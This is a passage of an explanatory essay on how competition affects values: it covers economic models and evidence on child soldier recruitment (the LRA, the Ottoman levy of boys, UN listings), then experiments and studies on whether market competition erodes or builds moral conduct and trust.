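Suppose a child has 80% of an adult's ability. An adult values leaving at 0, but a child, who fears dying on the way or being turned away by his family, values it at −1. If the leader chooses the best rewards and punishments for each, the model gives him these payoffs:

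| Conditions | Leader's payoff from an adult | Leader's payoff from a child |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing costs as much as rewarding | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Punishing costs a twentieth as much | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Punishing costs a twentieth as much, but the child can leave as easily as the adult | 0.24 | 0.14 |

In the second row, the leader does best to reward the adult 0.63 for success and punish him only 0.15 for failure, because anything harsher would drive him away. The leader offers the child a smaller reward, 0.50, and threatens a punishment of 2. The child stays and tries as hard as he can, because leaving looks just as bad to him. In the other two rows, the leader prefers the adult.

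Beber and Blattman proved more generally that if children are less able than adults, a leader never prefers them unless they are easier to indoctrinate or see worse prospects outside the group, no matter how easy it is to punish them. In the model, indoctrination makes effort less of a burden, since a child who comes to share the leader's aims will do more for the same reward. Easier punishment makes both advantages larger.

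The model also explains why coercion and child recruitment tend to occur together. In *the economics of child soldiering*, a summary of the theory, Blattman (2010) wrote that capable people run away if a group coerces them, because they know they have good alternatives. A leader who wants them has to pay them. With children, he can rely on threats. In *The Industrial Organization of Rebellion*, which presents an earlier version of the theory, Beber and Blattman concluded that coercing children is almost always better for the leader than rewarding them.

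Because the leader compares children with adults as recruits, well-meant policies can increase child recruitment. If a peace programme offers jobs to adults who desert but not to children, adults become harder to keep and the leader has more reason to recruit children. The model leaves out the leader's enemies, so in it a leader can gain from recruiting children even if no rival does. This differs from a multipolar trap, where the pressure comes from competitors.

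### How the Lord's Resistance Army kept its recruits

Beber and Blattman tested their assumptions on the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), which began fighting the Ugandan government in the late 1980s. Its leader, Joseph Kony, is a spirit medium who had little support even among his own people, the Acholi. In 1994 the government of Sudan began giving him weapons and bases, because Uganda was helping rebels in southern Sudan. The LRA abducted an estimated 60,000 to 80,000 young people. Kony risked little by punishing people, because he had little popular support to lose and his sponsor did not care about human rights.

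Small bands of rebels raided homesteads, usually at night, and took everyone who could carry loot. Kony often told the raiders to release children under 11 and adults past their mid-twenties once the loot was safe. After adjusting for the number of people of each age, the LRA abducted 14-year-olds about twice as often as nine-year-olds or 23-year-olds.

The researchers interviewed more than 100 former abductees, as well as commanders from both sides, and used a survey of 1,360 young men and women, about half of whom the LRA had abducted. They compared people the LRA had taken at different ages.

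| | Abducted at 11–13 | Abducted at 24–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time in the LRA | 12 months | 4.5 months |
| Time before getting a gun (males) | 4 months | 1.8 months |
| Received promises or propaganda | 42% | 79% |
| Felt loyal to the LRA at some point | 34% | 22% |
| Planned their escape | 49% | 61% |
| Knew where they were when they escaped | 38% | 49% |

Only 5% of abductees received a material reward, usually extra food. The LRA severely beat 54% of abductees and forced 12% to attack a relative or close friend, which made them afraid to go home. After the government offered an amnesty in 2000, Kony banned his troops from owning radios, and officers told anyone who had heard of the offer that it was a trick, so the children thought going home was more dangerous than it was.

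The youngest children in the LRA were loyal but fought badly, and adults fought better but left, so adolescents were the compromise. Commanders were most likely to trust those abducted between the ages of 15 and 19 to carry out orders and not run away. According to one of his bodyguards, Kony used to say that "his soldiers are young people because the adults always escaped".

This evidence is better than that in most research on soldiers because nobody volunteered and the raiders hardly selected whom they took. Differences between age groups are therefore unlikely to reflect who chose to join. However, some of the differences are small, and they rest on survivors' memories of terrible events, so the experiences of those who died are missing. The LRA also had almost no money, so its methods are a weaker guide to groups that can afford to pay.

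About a third of all abductees said they had felt loyal to the LRA or to Kony at some point, including 63% of those held for more than two months. One man who spent two years with the rebels recalled that he had imitated them to survive, then forgot he was pretending and "became a part of them". Violence and lies can thus produce sincere loyalty like that which usually comes from friendship, and the LRA used this loyalty to make people rob and abduct their own neighbours.

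### What abduction did to the recruits

The effects of soldiering are usually hard to measure because people who enlist may have been poorer or more aggressive to begin with. In *The Consequences of Child Soldiering*, Blattman and Annan (2010) avoided much of this problem by treating abduction as a natural experiment, an event that selects people almost at random. Before the worst of the war, the families of abducted boys owned about as much land and livestock as other families, and the parents had about as much schooling. The abducted boys differed mainly in age and in coming less often from very large households, which small bands of raiders may have found hard to control. Members of a local pro-government militia, by contrast, came from noticeably poorer families.

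Blattman and Annan started with food-aid lists and asked each family who had belonged to the household in 1996, so that their sample would include people who had since moved away. From these answers they drew 870 surviving young men and found 741, of whom the LRA had abducted 462. They deliberately included a larger share of abductees than the population had, and corrected for this in their estimates.

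Abducted men had about nine months less schooling than others of the same age from the same area, almost exactly the average time they had spent with the LRA. They were nearly twice as likely to be illiterate. They found work as often as other men, but their daily earnings were about a third lower, and they were about 40% less likely to do skilled work or run a small business. People the LRA took as children fared much like those it took as adults, perhaps because children more often went back to school.

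The psychological harm was concentrated in a minority. On average, abductees reported 15% more distress than other men, on a scale covering symptoms such as nightmares and constant worry. About a third of abductees were in the most distressed quarter of the sample, compared with 23% of other men. Men who had experienced or committed the most violence reported the most distress, whether or not the LRA had abducted them. Abductees got into fights no more often than other men, and fewer than 2% said their families or neighbours insulted or feared them.

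Former abductees in Uganda also became more active in politics. They were 28% more likely to have voted in a 2005 national referendum and about twice as likely to be community organisers, an elected post. Blattman (2009), in *From Violence to Voting*, attributed this largely to the violence they had witnessed. War survivors in other countries have also become more active in their communities, but in Uganda abduction did not affect participation outside politics.

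The comparison does not measure the full harm of the war, because the men who were never abducted had also grown up in a war zone. About 9% of the original sample never came back from the LRA, and most are presumably dead. When Blattman and Annan assumed the missing men would have changed the results as much as possible, the loss of earnings disappeared, but the greater distress and illiteracy remained. Most Acholi also welcomed returning abductees, while volunteers in a hated army might have a harder time at home.

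The harm from recruiting children falls on the recruits and their families, and much of it comes after the recruits have left the group, so a commander has no reason to consider it when he decides whom to recruit.

### Whether children help a group to fight

A commander may keep recruiting children because they are easy to control, even if they don't make his group fight better. But competition would spread the practice only if groups that recruit children lasted longer or won more often than groups that don't.

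In *The Impact of Child Soldiers on Rebel Groups’ Fighting Capacities*, Haer and Böhmelt collected data on 248 rebel groups active between 1989 and 2010. They recorded whether each group had no child soldiers, some, or a majority, and whether its ability to fight government forces was low or at least moderate. They counted a group again if its circumstances changed, which gave them 284 cases with complete information on both points.

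| Children in the group | Cases | Share with at least moderate fighting capacity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71 | 34% |
| Some, but under half | 161 | 27% |
| More than half | 52 | 46% |

Groups made up mostly of children were the strongest, but groups with some children were weaker than those with none. After adjusting for other causes, such as a group's access to weapons, Haer and Böhmelt estimated that going from no children to a majority raised the chance of at least moderate capacity by 11 percentage points. In their fullest analysis, a difference this clear would appear nearly one time in ten even if children had no effect. Weapons and natural resources mattered much more.

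Children could strengthen a group without being good fighters. They can carry supplies and gather information, which frees adults to fight, and they may desert less often. But the data cannot show that children made the groups stronger, because strong groups can also seize more children. Haer and Böhmelt did not measure what it takes to train and control children, so they could not tell whether recruiting them is worthwhile. They also counted 12-year-olds and 17-year-olds the same way. Fighting capacity also does not guarantee victory. The LRA, which they rated as strong, never came close to governing Uganda.

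In a later article, *Could rebel child soldiers prolong civil wars?*, Haer and Böhmelt argued that child recruits narrow the gap in strength between rebels and the state, which lets rebels hold out longer. They also argued in *Child soldiers as time bombs?* (2016) that the practice may make a new war more likely after the first one ends. If they are right, child recruitment could persist because it helps weak groups survive, even though few of them ever take power.

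### The Ottoman levy of boys

States have recruited children too, and the Ottoman Empire did so with great success for more than two centuries. From the late fourteenth century, its officials visited Christian villages, mainly in the Balkans, every few years and took some of the boys, often about one from every forty households. Most were between 8 and 18. The officials had them converted to Islam, sent many to live with Turkish farming families, and later trained most as janissaries, the sultan's elite infantry. The most able went to the palace, and several became grand vizier, the highest official in the empire.

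The sultans wanted soldiers and officials who depended entirely on them. A boy far from his family, with a new name and religion, had nobody else to serve and no easy way home. In this respect the levy resembled the LRA's methods. But the Ottoman state was rich and could also offer regular pay and the hope of high office, so some families tried to get their sons chosen. Others hid their sons or married them off early to keep them from being taken. The levy continued even though Islamic law protected the sultan's Christian subjects from enslavement, which made it hard to justify even by the empire's own rules.

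Moral objections do not seem to have ended the levy of boys. Janissaries had privileges that Muslim families wanted for their own sons, and during the sixteenth century the corps began to admit janissaries' sons and other outsiders. In 1593 a long war began with the Habsburgs, who ruled Austria and the western edge of Hungary. It required many more men with muskets than the slow system of raising boys could supply. The corps roughly tripled between the 1560s and 1609, to more than 37,000 men. Levies became rare during the seventeenth century and stopped early in the eighteenth.

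Military competition made the levy useful while the sultans needed a small, loyal force. They later needed a large army to compete, which helped make the levy obsolete. That fits Beber and Blattman's reasoning, since a ruler with plenty of willing adults has little to gain from seizing children. The change did not make the empire gentler in general, and it weakened the sultans' control over the janissaries, who later overthrew several sultans.

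### Who can make it expensive

A rebel leader who gets food, shelter and information from villagers has reason not to abduct their children. A leader with a foreign sponsor or a diamond mine needs the villagers less. To see whether this affects recruitment, Beber and Blattman studied 40 rebel groups from a random sample of African conflicts between 1980 and 2004. They gathered information from news reports and academic work, then asked specialists on each group to check it.

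Groups with support from a foreign government were about 40 percentage points more likely to force children to fight. Most of these sponsors were other African states, which seldom seemed to care how the rebels behaved. Groups that had local support when they started were 21 to 29 points less likely to do so, but with so few groups this difference could easily be due to chance. The link with natural resources was weaker still, although *Why Resource-Exploiting Rebels Are More Likely To Forcibly Recruit Children*, published by Leiden Security and Global Affairs, summarises more recent research that supports it.

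These results come from sparse records. Where Beber and Blattman found no evidence of a source of support, they had to assume there was none, and for most groups nobody had surveyed the fighters. A group may also have lost its local support because it abducted children. The link with foreign sponsors is harder to explain this way, since few governments would help a rebel group because it abducts children.

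Vera Achvarina and Simon Reich (2006) found that rebels recruited fewer children where security forces guarded refugee camps, which suggests that commanders take children partly because they are easy to reach. Robert Tynes and Bryan Early (2011) argued that rebels have more to gain from child soldiers than governments do and face fewer constraints. Longer wars are also more likely to involve children, perhaps because groups run out of willing adults. Trace Lasley and Clayton Thyne found that rebels who want their own state use child soldiers less often, which may be because they need other countries to recognise it.

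### Laws, trials and lists

International law has made recruiting children riskier, at least in principle. The International Criminal Court (ICC) can prosecute anyone who recruits children under 15 or uses them to fight. In 2000 the UN General Assembly adopted the Optional Protocol on children in armed conflict, a treaty that took effect in 2002. It bars governments from conscripting anyone under 18 and requires them to take all feasible steps to keep younger soldiers out of combat. Governments may accept volunteers from the age of 16, but under the treaty rebel groups should not recruit anyone under 18, even volunteers.

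The ICC has convicted so few people in two decades that a commander who recruits children can reasonably expect never to face trial. Its first trial was of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader. Judges halted the case twice before convicting him in 2012 of recruiting and using children and sentencing him to 14 years in prison. The court convicted another Congolese commander, Bosco Ntaganda, in 2019. In 2021 it convicted Dominic Ongwen, an LRA commander whom the LRA had abducted as a boy. Kony has avoided arrest since the court issued a warrant for him in 2005, and the UN says his group recruited or used eight children in the Central African Republic in 2025.

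The UN also names offenders in an annual list. To get off the list, a government or armed group must agree to a plan for releasing the children in its ranks and then carry it out. According to AP's *UN reports record violations of children in conflict* (2026), the latest list includes the forces of eight governments and 67 armed groups. The UN's figures for five countries show how differently these groups use children.

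| Country | Children recruited or used in 2025 | Of these, known to have had combat roles | Main recruiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 1,397 | 421 | About 60 groups and forces |
| Haiti | 892 | 378 | Criminal gangs |
| Colombia | 371 | 57 | Mostly breakaway factions of the FARC rebels |
| Central African Republic | 234 | 65 | Mostly rebel coalitions |
| Afghanistan | 204 | 62 | The Taliban |

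The worldwide total of 6,607 was lower than the 7,402 that the UN verified for 2024. The UN counts only the cases it can confirm. Funding for child protection fell, and the UN withdrew peacekeepers and other staff who used to check reports, so the lower total may not mean that fewer children are fighting.

Pressure seems to have worked best on governments. Beber and Blattman reported that by 2011 the UN had reached or begun working towards an agreement with every state accused of enlisting children. Congo's government agreed to a plan in 2012, and in 2025 the UN attributed only one of the country's 1,397 cases to its army. But the UN also asked the government to stop its allies from recruiting children, so some of the recruitment may have moved to allied militias.

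Governments also lose less than rebels do when they stop recruiting children, since they can usually pay or conscript adults. They have been much less willing to give up methods that help them in battle. In 2025 government forces killed and maimed more children than armed groups did, and committed most of the serious violations against children that the UN verified.

Nobody has cleanly measured the effect of sanctions alone. Since 2008, American law has restricted military aid to governments that recruit child soldiers or support militias that do, but presidents can waive the restriction and often have. Listing has sometimes led to negotiations. In 2025 the Taliban released 185 boys after talks with the UN, and three armed groups in the Central African Republic released 155 children. The same groups recruited others that year, so the releases are stronger evidence that these groups are open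 to bargaining than that the practice is ending.

Criminal gangs may be the hardest to influence, because they do not need foreign recognition. Watchlist's *Recommendations to the Security Council* (2026) notes that the UN added three Haitian gangs to its list this year for recruiting children, among other abuses. The Viv Ansanm gang coalition was already listed, and the UN attributed at least 159 of Haiti's cases in 2025 to its factions.

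In the model, punishment is one way to make leaders lose interest in recruiting children. Another is for the children to learn that they can safely leave. In 2000, Ugandan organisations began broadcasting radio messages that told abductees about the amnesty and promised them a welcome. Hunters taught young people to find their way by the shapes of the hills and rocks, and children who had escaped taught younger relatives how to do it. One rebel commander told Beber and Blattman that by 2004 the broadcasts had led to orders to stop abducting people, because every newcomer would tell the others about the amnesty and many would desert. The LRA had stopped abducting people in Uganda by 2005, but the broadcasts were not the only pressure on Kony. The Ugandan army had also driven the LRA from its bases in Sudan in 2002.

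## What market competition does to trust and moral conduct

Employers have hired children for some of the same reasons as armed groups, because children are cheap and easier to control than adults. But employers compete for customers, who can take their money elsewhere, rather than for territory. Writers have long disagreed about whether commerce improves people's conduct. Montesquieu wrote in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that it "polishes and softens barbaric ways", and David Hume and Adam Smith also linked trade with good manners. Rousseau and Marx thought commerce made conduct worse. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who has tested these claims in small societies, concludes that both sides are partly right.

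Competition could both improve and corrupt a Victorian baker's conduct. He had to be polite and give fair weight, or his customers would go to the shop next door. But many bakers whitened poor flour with alum, which customers could not easily detect, and a baker who refused had to charge more or earn less.

### How competition spreads a wrong that saves money

Shleifer (2004) argued in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* that competition can spread unethical conduct, usually blamed on greed, even among business owners who would rather behave well. He treated ethical conduct as a normal good, meaning that people choose more of it as their income rises.

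Suppose a shoemaker sells 10,000 pairs a year, and a pair costs $10 to make with adult workers or $9 with children.

| Price of a pair | Profit with adults | Profit with children | Share of profit lost by hiring adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12.00 | $20,000 | $30,000 | One third |
| $10.50 | $5,000 | $15,000 | Two thirds |
| $9.50 | −$5,000 | $5,000 | More than all of it |

Hiring adults instead of children costs a shoemaker an extra $10,000 a year, whatever the price of shoes. He may accept that when shoes sell for $12. As his rivals hire children and cut their prices, his income falls and the $10,000 takes up more of it, until at $9.50 he has to hire children or close. Families can put similar pressure on each other, since a household whose children work can outbid its neighbours for food.

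Competition can spread bribery when a bribe saves the briber money. Suppose an importer owes $1,000 in duty, and a customs officer lets the goods through for a bribe of $300. The importer saves $700 and can undercut honest rivals, and neither man has a reason to tell the police. An officer who demands $300 on top of the duty raises the importer's costs, so the importer may well report him. But Shleifer pointed out that even this kind of bribery can spread where senior officials sell government posts, because only people who expect to collect plenty of bribes can afford to buy one.

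Global Anticorruption Blog's *What Is the Effect of Market Competition on Corruption?* sets out an argument that competition can reduce corruption by lowering firms' profits, which leaves less for officials to extort. This argument applies to officials who threaten firms, whereas Shleifer was mainly concerned with officials who help firms cheat the state. Competition could therefore reduce extortion while increasing collusion.

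Shleifer found the same pressure in rich countries. During the stock market bubble of the late 1990s, companies that exaggerated their earnings could drive up their share prices, then use the expensive shares to buy other companies. Companies that reported honestly risked being taken over. Shleifer also thought that some practices people condemn might not be harmful. Child labor, for example, may keep a child from going hungry when the family is poor, cannot borrow money and has no school nearby.

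### Whether customers and growth can reverse it

Shleifer doubted that customers would end child labour, because most want cheap shoes and don't care who makes them. Protesters can put pressure on a company like Nike, whose famous name lets it charge more, but they have little influence over a subcontractor with no profit to spare. He also expected regulation to fail where governments are too weak to enforce it.

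Davies's *Abstinence from Child Labor and Profit Seeking* shows that refusing to use child labour can sometimes be profitable. In its model, two firms compete on price for customers who differ in how much they care about child labour. If the firms sell identical products, each keeps undercutting the other. If one promises to employ only adults, it can charge concerned customers more while its rival serves the rest, and both firms make larger profits. This may explain why firms that avoid child labour don't always support a ban on importing goods made with it.

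Some customers do choose products on ethical grounds. When Jens Hainmueller, Michael Hiscox and Sandra Sequeira put Fair Trade labels on coffee in American supermarkets, its sales rose by almost 10%. But a label helps only if customers believe it, and they cannot inspect the farm. In Davies's model, the second firm also still employs the children.

Shleifer expected competition to improve conduct in the long run because it makes societies richer. Richer people can afford ethical goods and inspectors, and he thought they also tend to adopt a morality that includes more outsiders. But competition may hold down an owner's profit however rich the country becomes, so the extra demand for ethical conduct has to come mainly from customers, voters, and parents who no longer need their children's wages.

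The evidence on child labour fits this fairly well. Edmonds and Pavcnik, in *International Trade and Child Labor*, used geography to estimate how much countries would trade regardless of their labour standards. In the average country, 10% more trade was associated with about 7% less child labour. Most of this link disappeared once they allowed for differences in income, so trade seems to have helped mainly by making people richer, if it helped at all. The International Labour Organization and UNICEF estimated in 2025 that 138 million children were in child labour, down from 246 million in 2000. Economic growth, laws and new schools all contributed to the fall. About three fifths of the children still in child labour work in agriculture, many for their own families, so competition between exporting factories can explain only part of the problem.

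### The life of a mouse

Shleifer's argument concerns what owners can afford, but market dealings might also change what people are willing to do when they are under no financial pressure. To test this, Falk and Szech (*Morals and Markets*, 2013) measured how little money people would accept to let a mouse die. The 787 participants in Bonn saw a video of mice suffocating in gas. The mice at stake were real, and laboratories that no longer needed them would otherwise have killed them all.

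In an experiment by Falk and Szech, some participants chose alone between receiving 10 euros and saving a mouse's life. Others bargained in pairs, as buyer and seller, over how to divide 20 euros, which they received only if they agreed to let the mouse die. Among those who chose alone, 46% took the money, while 72% of sellers were willing to let the mouse die for 10 euros or less. Falk and Szech concluded that market interaction tends to lower moral values.

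Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, thought the result showed the reverse, because the participants who chose alone were the ones in a typical market. Shoppers rarely bargain, and someone choosing between ordinary and fair-trade chocolate faces fixed prices, much as those participants did. Breyer and Weimann also counted the dead mice and found that almost the same share died when people chose alone (45.9%) as when they bargained (47.7%).

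Falk and Szech had argued that the second figure was high because both people must agree to a bargain. If 45.9% of people would accept 10 euros, both members would accept in only 21% of pairs (0.459 × 0.459). Breyer and Weimann replied that pairs need not divide the money equally. A person who wants 14 euros can still reach a deal with one who will take 6, so more than 21% of pairs should be able to agree.

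Their other objection was that the two situations differed in too many ways. People who bargained shared responsibility, and they played ten rounds, of which only one counted. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of bargaining from that of repetition. In their experiment, pairs of students in Zurich could take up to 20 Swiss francs between them or let the researchers donate 60 francs for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. Either one student decided for the pair or both bargained, once or ten times. The table shows how many were willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less, counting each person's lowest price in any round.

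| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One student decides | 41% | 69% |
| Two students bargain | 42% | 75% |

The difference between the top left and bottom right figures reproduces Falk and Szech's result, but most of it came from repetition. Bargaining made almost no difference in a single round, and the difference over ten rounds is small enough that it could be due to chance.

Part of that change comes from how people were counted, since someone who wavers has ten chances to name a low price. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's median price instead, the figure for ten rounds fell to 57% in both groups, still well above 41%. They suggested that people who had behaved well in one round may have felt entitled to behave worse in another. If so, the finding has some bearing on real markets, where traders face the same temptations every day. But officials and doctors face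 them every day too. Bartling and colleagues also did not claim that markets never erode moral values.

### Forty-five experiments on one question

The dispute over the mice shows how much can depend on the details of an experiment. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, therefore asked research teams to design their own tests of whether competition affects moral behaviour. Ninety-five teams submitted designs. The organisers picked 50 at random, and 45 of those teams delivered a working experiment. The organisers then assigned each of 18,123 online participants to one design, in a version with or without competition.

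One team paid people 10p for each puzzle they claimed to have solved, plus 70p in the competitive version for claiming more than a rival, and measured immorality by how much people exaggerated. Another team had people position sliders on a screen, with a £10 prize for the best of 25 in the competitive version, and then asked how much of 50p they would give to charity. A third team awarded symbolic medals for a word task and then let people raise or reduce one another's money.

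Competition made behaviour very slightly less moral on average, by 0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). If one person who had competed and one who had not were picked at random, the one who had not competed would behave more morally about 52% of the time.

Results varied between designs far more than chance would explain. Seven designs showed a statistically significant fall in moral behaviour, two showed a significant rise, and 36 showed neither. Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effect varied between designs with a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. Generalising from any one of these experiments, or from the one with mice, could easily lead to the wrong conclusion.

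Huber and colleagues could not find out why the effect varied between designs. They compared designs by whether they measured cheating, donations or generosity, whether they offered cash prizes, and whether bad behaviour helped people win. These features explained only about 6% of the variation, although with 45 designs the comparison could easily have missed something. In four designs, more people had dropped out of one version than the other, and excluding those designs reduced the average effect to 0.066. The participants were also strangers who competed briefly for small sums, so they had little time to build a reputation and their livelihoods were not at stake.

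### Rivalry between firms

Darwin expected tribes of loyal members to defeat others, and firms might be under similar pressure, since staff who hoard information or leave the work to colleagues can ruin a company with strong rivals. Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2018), in *The Origins of Human Pro-Sociality*, tested whether competition between firms makes their employees more trusting. They measured trust with a standard survey question, quoted in VoxEU's *Competition builds trust*, on whether respondents think that "most people can be trusted or that you can't be too careful".

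Among 614 American workers, those in more competitive industries were more trusting. Where the 50 largest firms' share of an industry's sales was 10 percentage points lower, the share of its workers who trusted most people was about 2 points higher. Trusting people might choose to work in more competitive industries, so Francois and colleagues looked for a change in competition that workers had not chosen.

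Francois and colleagues studied trust in American states, which lifted restrictions on out-of-state banks at different times from the late 1970s to the early 1990s. Credit became easier to get, more new firms opened and more old ones closed. Trust hardly changed for three years after a state's reform and then began to rise. Francois and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.6 percentage points a year relative to what they would otherwise have expected in that state.

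The reforms could have affected trust in other ways. Thorsten Beck, Ross Levine and Alexey Levkov found that bank deregulation also raised the incomes of poorer people, which may have made them more trusting. Trust fell across the United States over these decades, so any benefit from competition was too small to offset whatever was reducing it.

Francois and colleagues used German surveys to follow the same people for up to ten years. People tended to become more trusting after moving to a more competitive industry and less trusting after moving to a less competitive one. This is the best of the survey evidence because those who moved to more competitive industries did not earn more, and their trust had not already been rising. The change was modest, though, and about 71% of people gave the same answer about trust five years later.

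The researchers also ran an experiment in Paris. Two people each received 10 euros and decided how much to put into a shared pool. The experimenters increased the pool by half and divided it equally, so people got back only 75 cents for each euro they put in. Everyone changed partners after each of the 19 rounds. In the ordinary version, the median contribution started at around 2 euros and ended well below 1. In the competitive version, a pair received its pool only if it had contributed at least as much as a rival pair, and the median soon rose above 6 euros. Afterwards, 67% of those in the competitive version gave a trusting answer to the survey question, against 51% of those in the ordinary version.

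The higher contributions do not show greater generosity, because the rivalry gave people a selfish reason to contribute. If everyone else puts in 10 euros, a person who does the same ends with 15, while a person who puts in 9 makes the pair lose and ends with only the 1 euro held back. Seeing a rival contribute a lot raised people's trust as much as seeing a partner do so, even though the rival's contribution made them poorer. Francois and colleagues inferred that trust rose because people had learned something about how others behave, and not just because winning money had cheered them up.

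Francois says in *Outside competition breeds more trust among coworkers* (2018), a summary from his university, that employers who cannot get staff to cooperate are likely to lose to those who can. Employers seem to value cooperative people. Kosse and Tincani found in *Prosociality predicts labor market success around the world* (2020) that, among about 80,000 people in 76 countries, those more inclined to help and trust others did better at work. But success may also make people more helpful and trusting, and a firm that wants its staff to be loyal to one another can still deceive its customers.

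### Fairness in societies with and without markets

Workers in an uncompetitive industry still live in a market economy, so to study the effect of markets themselves, researchers have compared people who buy and sell a great deal with people who grow, hunt or gather most of what they need. Henrich and his colleagues began with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything.

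In a later study, published in 2010, the group also used a dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give another, who has to accept it. Players did not know who their partners were. The researchers measured market integration by the share of a household's food that it bought. The Hadza of Tanzania, who foraged nearly all their food, gave away about a quarter of the money on average, while people in a small town in Missouri, who bought all their food, gave nearly half. Across 15 societies, people who bought more of their food generally made more equal offers.

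Such fairness also has sources other than markets. In the group's earlier research, the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia offered their partners more than half on average. They barter whale meat for crops, but the researchers attributed their offers mainly to how they hunt, in large crews with detailed rules for dividing a whale. The link with markets is also weaker in some places. *Market interactions, trust and reciprocity*, which reviews this research, notes that David Tracer found only weak support for it.

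The effect of markets is hard to isolate by comparing societies, because those with markets also differ from those without them in religion, schooling and much else. Gustav Agneman and Esther Chevrot-Bianco avoided much of this problem by comparing neighbours. Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Hand Increases Trust, Cooperation, and Universal Moral Action* (2022) reports their experiments on rule-breaking with 543 people in 13 villages in Greenland, where some villagers take part in the market and others hardly do. Market participants behaved more morally towards anonymous strangers than the other villagers, who treated people from their own village better than outsiders. Market participation was not randomly assigned, but the difference remained after the researchers allowed for income, childhood, kinship and religion.

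Enke (2023), in *Market exposure and human morality*, studied the folklore of 943 pre-industrial societies. He recorded which moral ideas and which of 30 ideas about trade and money appeared in each society's stories. Folklore that mentioned markets more also mentioned trust, guilt and helpfulness more, and gave more weight to values such as justice and tolerance relative to family and obedience. The pattern also held when he compared only societies less than 100 kilometres apart.

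To find out whether markets came first, Enke used two features of geography that encourage trade: being near old trade routes and having a mix of environments that produce different goods. Societies with either feature had more market-related stories and more of the moral ideas. For this to be evidence that markets changed morality, geography must have affected morality only through markets. But trade routes also carried religions, including Islam, that teach morality. Counting words can also mislead, as Enke acknowledged, because a story about generosity may be making fun of it.

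These studies concern how much people trade, not how hard they have to compete. A village shopkeeper with no rivals still gets practice dealing with strangers. Chen and Reinhart, in *Markets and Morality*, came closer to testing competition by randomly assigning workers in several countries to different pay schemes. In poor countries, tournament pay, which rewards people for doing better than others, made workers more committed to moral rules, especially in their treatment of outsiders. It also led more productive workers to give more to charity and less productive workers to give less. In richer countries, the effect on moral rules reversed, and the effect on donations was too small to distinguish from chance. The split in donations resembles Shleifer's account, in which people who prosper from competition can afford to behave more ethically.

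### Who competes, and what others can see

Some of the disagreement arises because rivalry between teams rewards different conduct from rivalry between individuals. A salesman gains from a colleague's failure if his bonus depends on beating that colleague, but he has a reason to help the colleague if it depends on beating another firm.

Experiments that include both kinds of rivalry support this. In *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game* (Eckel, Fatas and colleagues, 2016), groups contributed to a shared pool. Contributions became very high when the researchers removed the lowest-earning groups from the game, but did not rise when they removed the lowest-earning individuals instead. In *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, rivalry between groups also raised average earnings, which punishment often fails to do because punishing people is expensive.

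Liu, Lin and Xin (2014), in *The Effects of Within- and Between-Group Competition on Trust and Trustworthiness*, studied people who already knew each other. In their game, one person entrusted money to another, who decided how much to return. People entrusted more when there was competition, whether within or between groups, than when there was none. But when members of the same group competed with each other, they returned less. More trust therefore does not always mean better conduct. This is a reason for caution about the surveys of American and German workers, which measured only trust.

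Conduct also depends on whether others can see misconduct and respond to it. *Improving Trust in Declaration-Based Exchange*, a recent paper on competition and contracts, describes earlier experiments on partner choice, in which people chose whom to trust. Competition to be chosen largely removed the problem of dishonesty, as long as people had even a little information about others' past behavior. People may also treat others well because others have treated them well. Johansson-Stenman, Kirchler and colleagues, in *Mean markets or kind commerce?*, found mostly supportive evidence that market dealings can encourage good conduct in this way.

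The American bank Wells Fargo had neither safeguard. Its managers set staff demanding individual sales targets, and customers could not easily see what staff were doing. Between 2011 and 2016 the bank dismissed about 5,300 employees over accounts customers had not asked for.

Customers who can see a seller's misconduct sometimes prefer it. In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet pollution limits, and drivers want their cars to pass. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel analysed about 28 million of these tests in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, which suggests that they were overlooking faults to keep their customers. Competition made garages more lenient with drivers, which harmed everyone who breathed the exhaust. Like those bystanders, mice, leprosy patients and most child workers cannot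 punish a seller by shopping elsewhere.

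## What happens to values when selection is weak

A garage owner with a private fortune could fail every car that pollutes too much and stay open for years after most drivers had gone elsewhere. His fortune gives him what Mowshowitz calls slack. Societies have slack when food is plentiful and enemies are weak or far away. Some writers think slack lets people keep values that competition would force them to give up. Others think values decay when survival no longer depends on them.

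### Room to spare

In his essay on multipolar traps, Alexander imagines rats that reach an empty island, find plenty to eat and spend their spare time making art. After a few generations the island is full, and rats that give up art to look for food replace those that don't. Alexander thinks spare resources still protect human art and kindness, much as spare food protected the rats' art for a while.

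In *Studies On Slack* (2020), Alexander argued that slack can also help competitors improve. He imagined eyeless animals that can evolve eyes only one part at a time. An eye has three parts, which are useless until an animal has all of them, and each part makes the animal need 1% more food. If the fittest always survive, animals with one part die out before any descendant acquires the next. Eyes can evolve only where selection is weaker, for example in a small, isolated valley where luck matters more than a slightly larger appetite. But with no selection at all, eyes would not spread even if a few animals grew them, so the best conditions lie somewhere in between.

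No animal can relax the competition by itself, because it would lose to the others, but groups can relax it with rules. For example, if a university reviews its researchers every year, someone with five fashionable papers will beat a colleague who has taken only the first of several steps towards a major discovery. Tenure protects the colleague, whose discovery may make the university famous. Alexander expected competition between universities to spread such rules if they work, although he thought politics and resistance to change often get in the way.

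In these examples the slack eventually brings an advantage, since animals with eyes outcompete blind ones and universities benefit from discoveries. Art, or kindness to people who can never return it, may bring no advantage even in the long run, in which case it lasts only as long as the surplus does.

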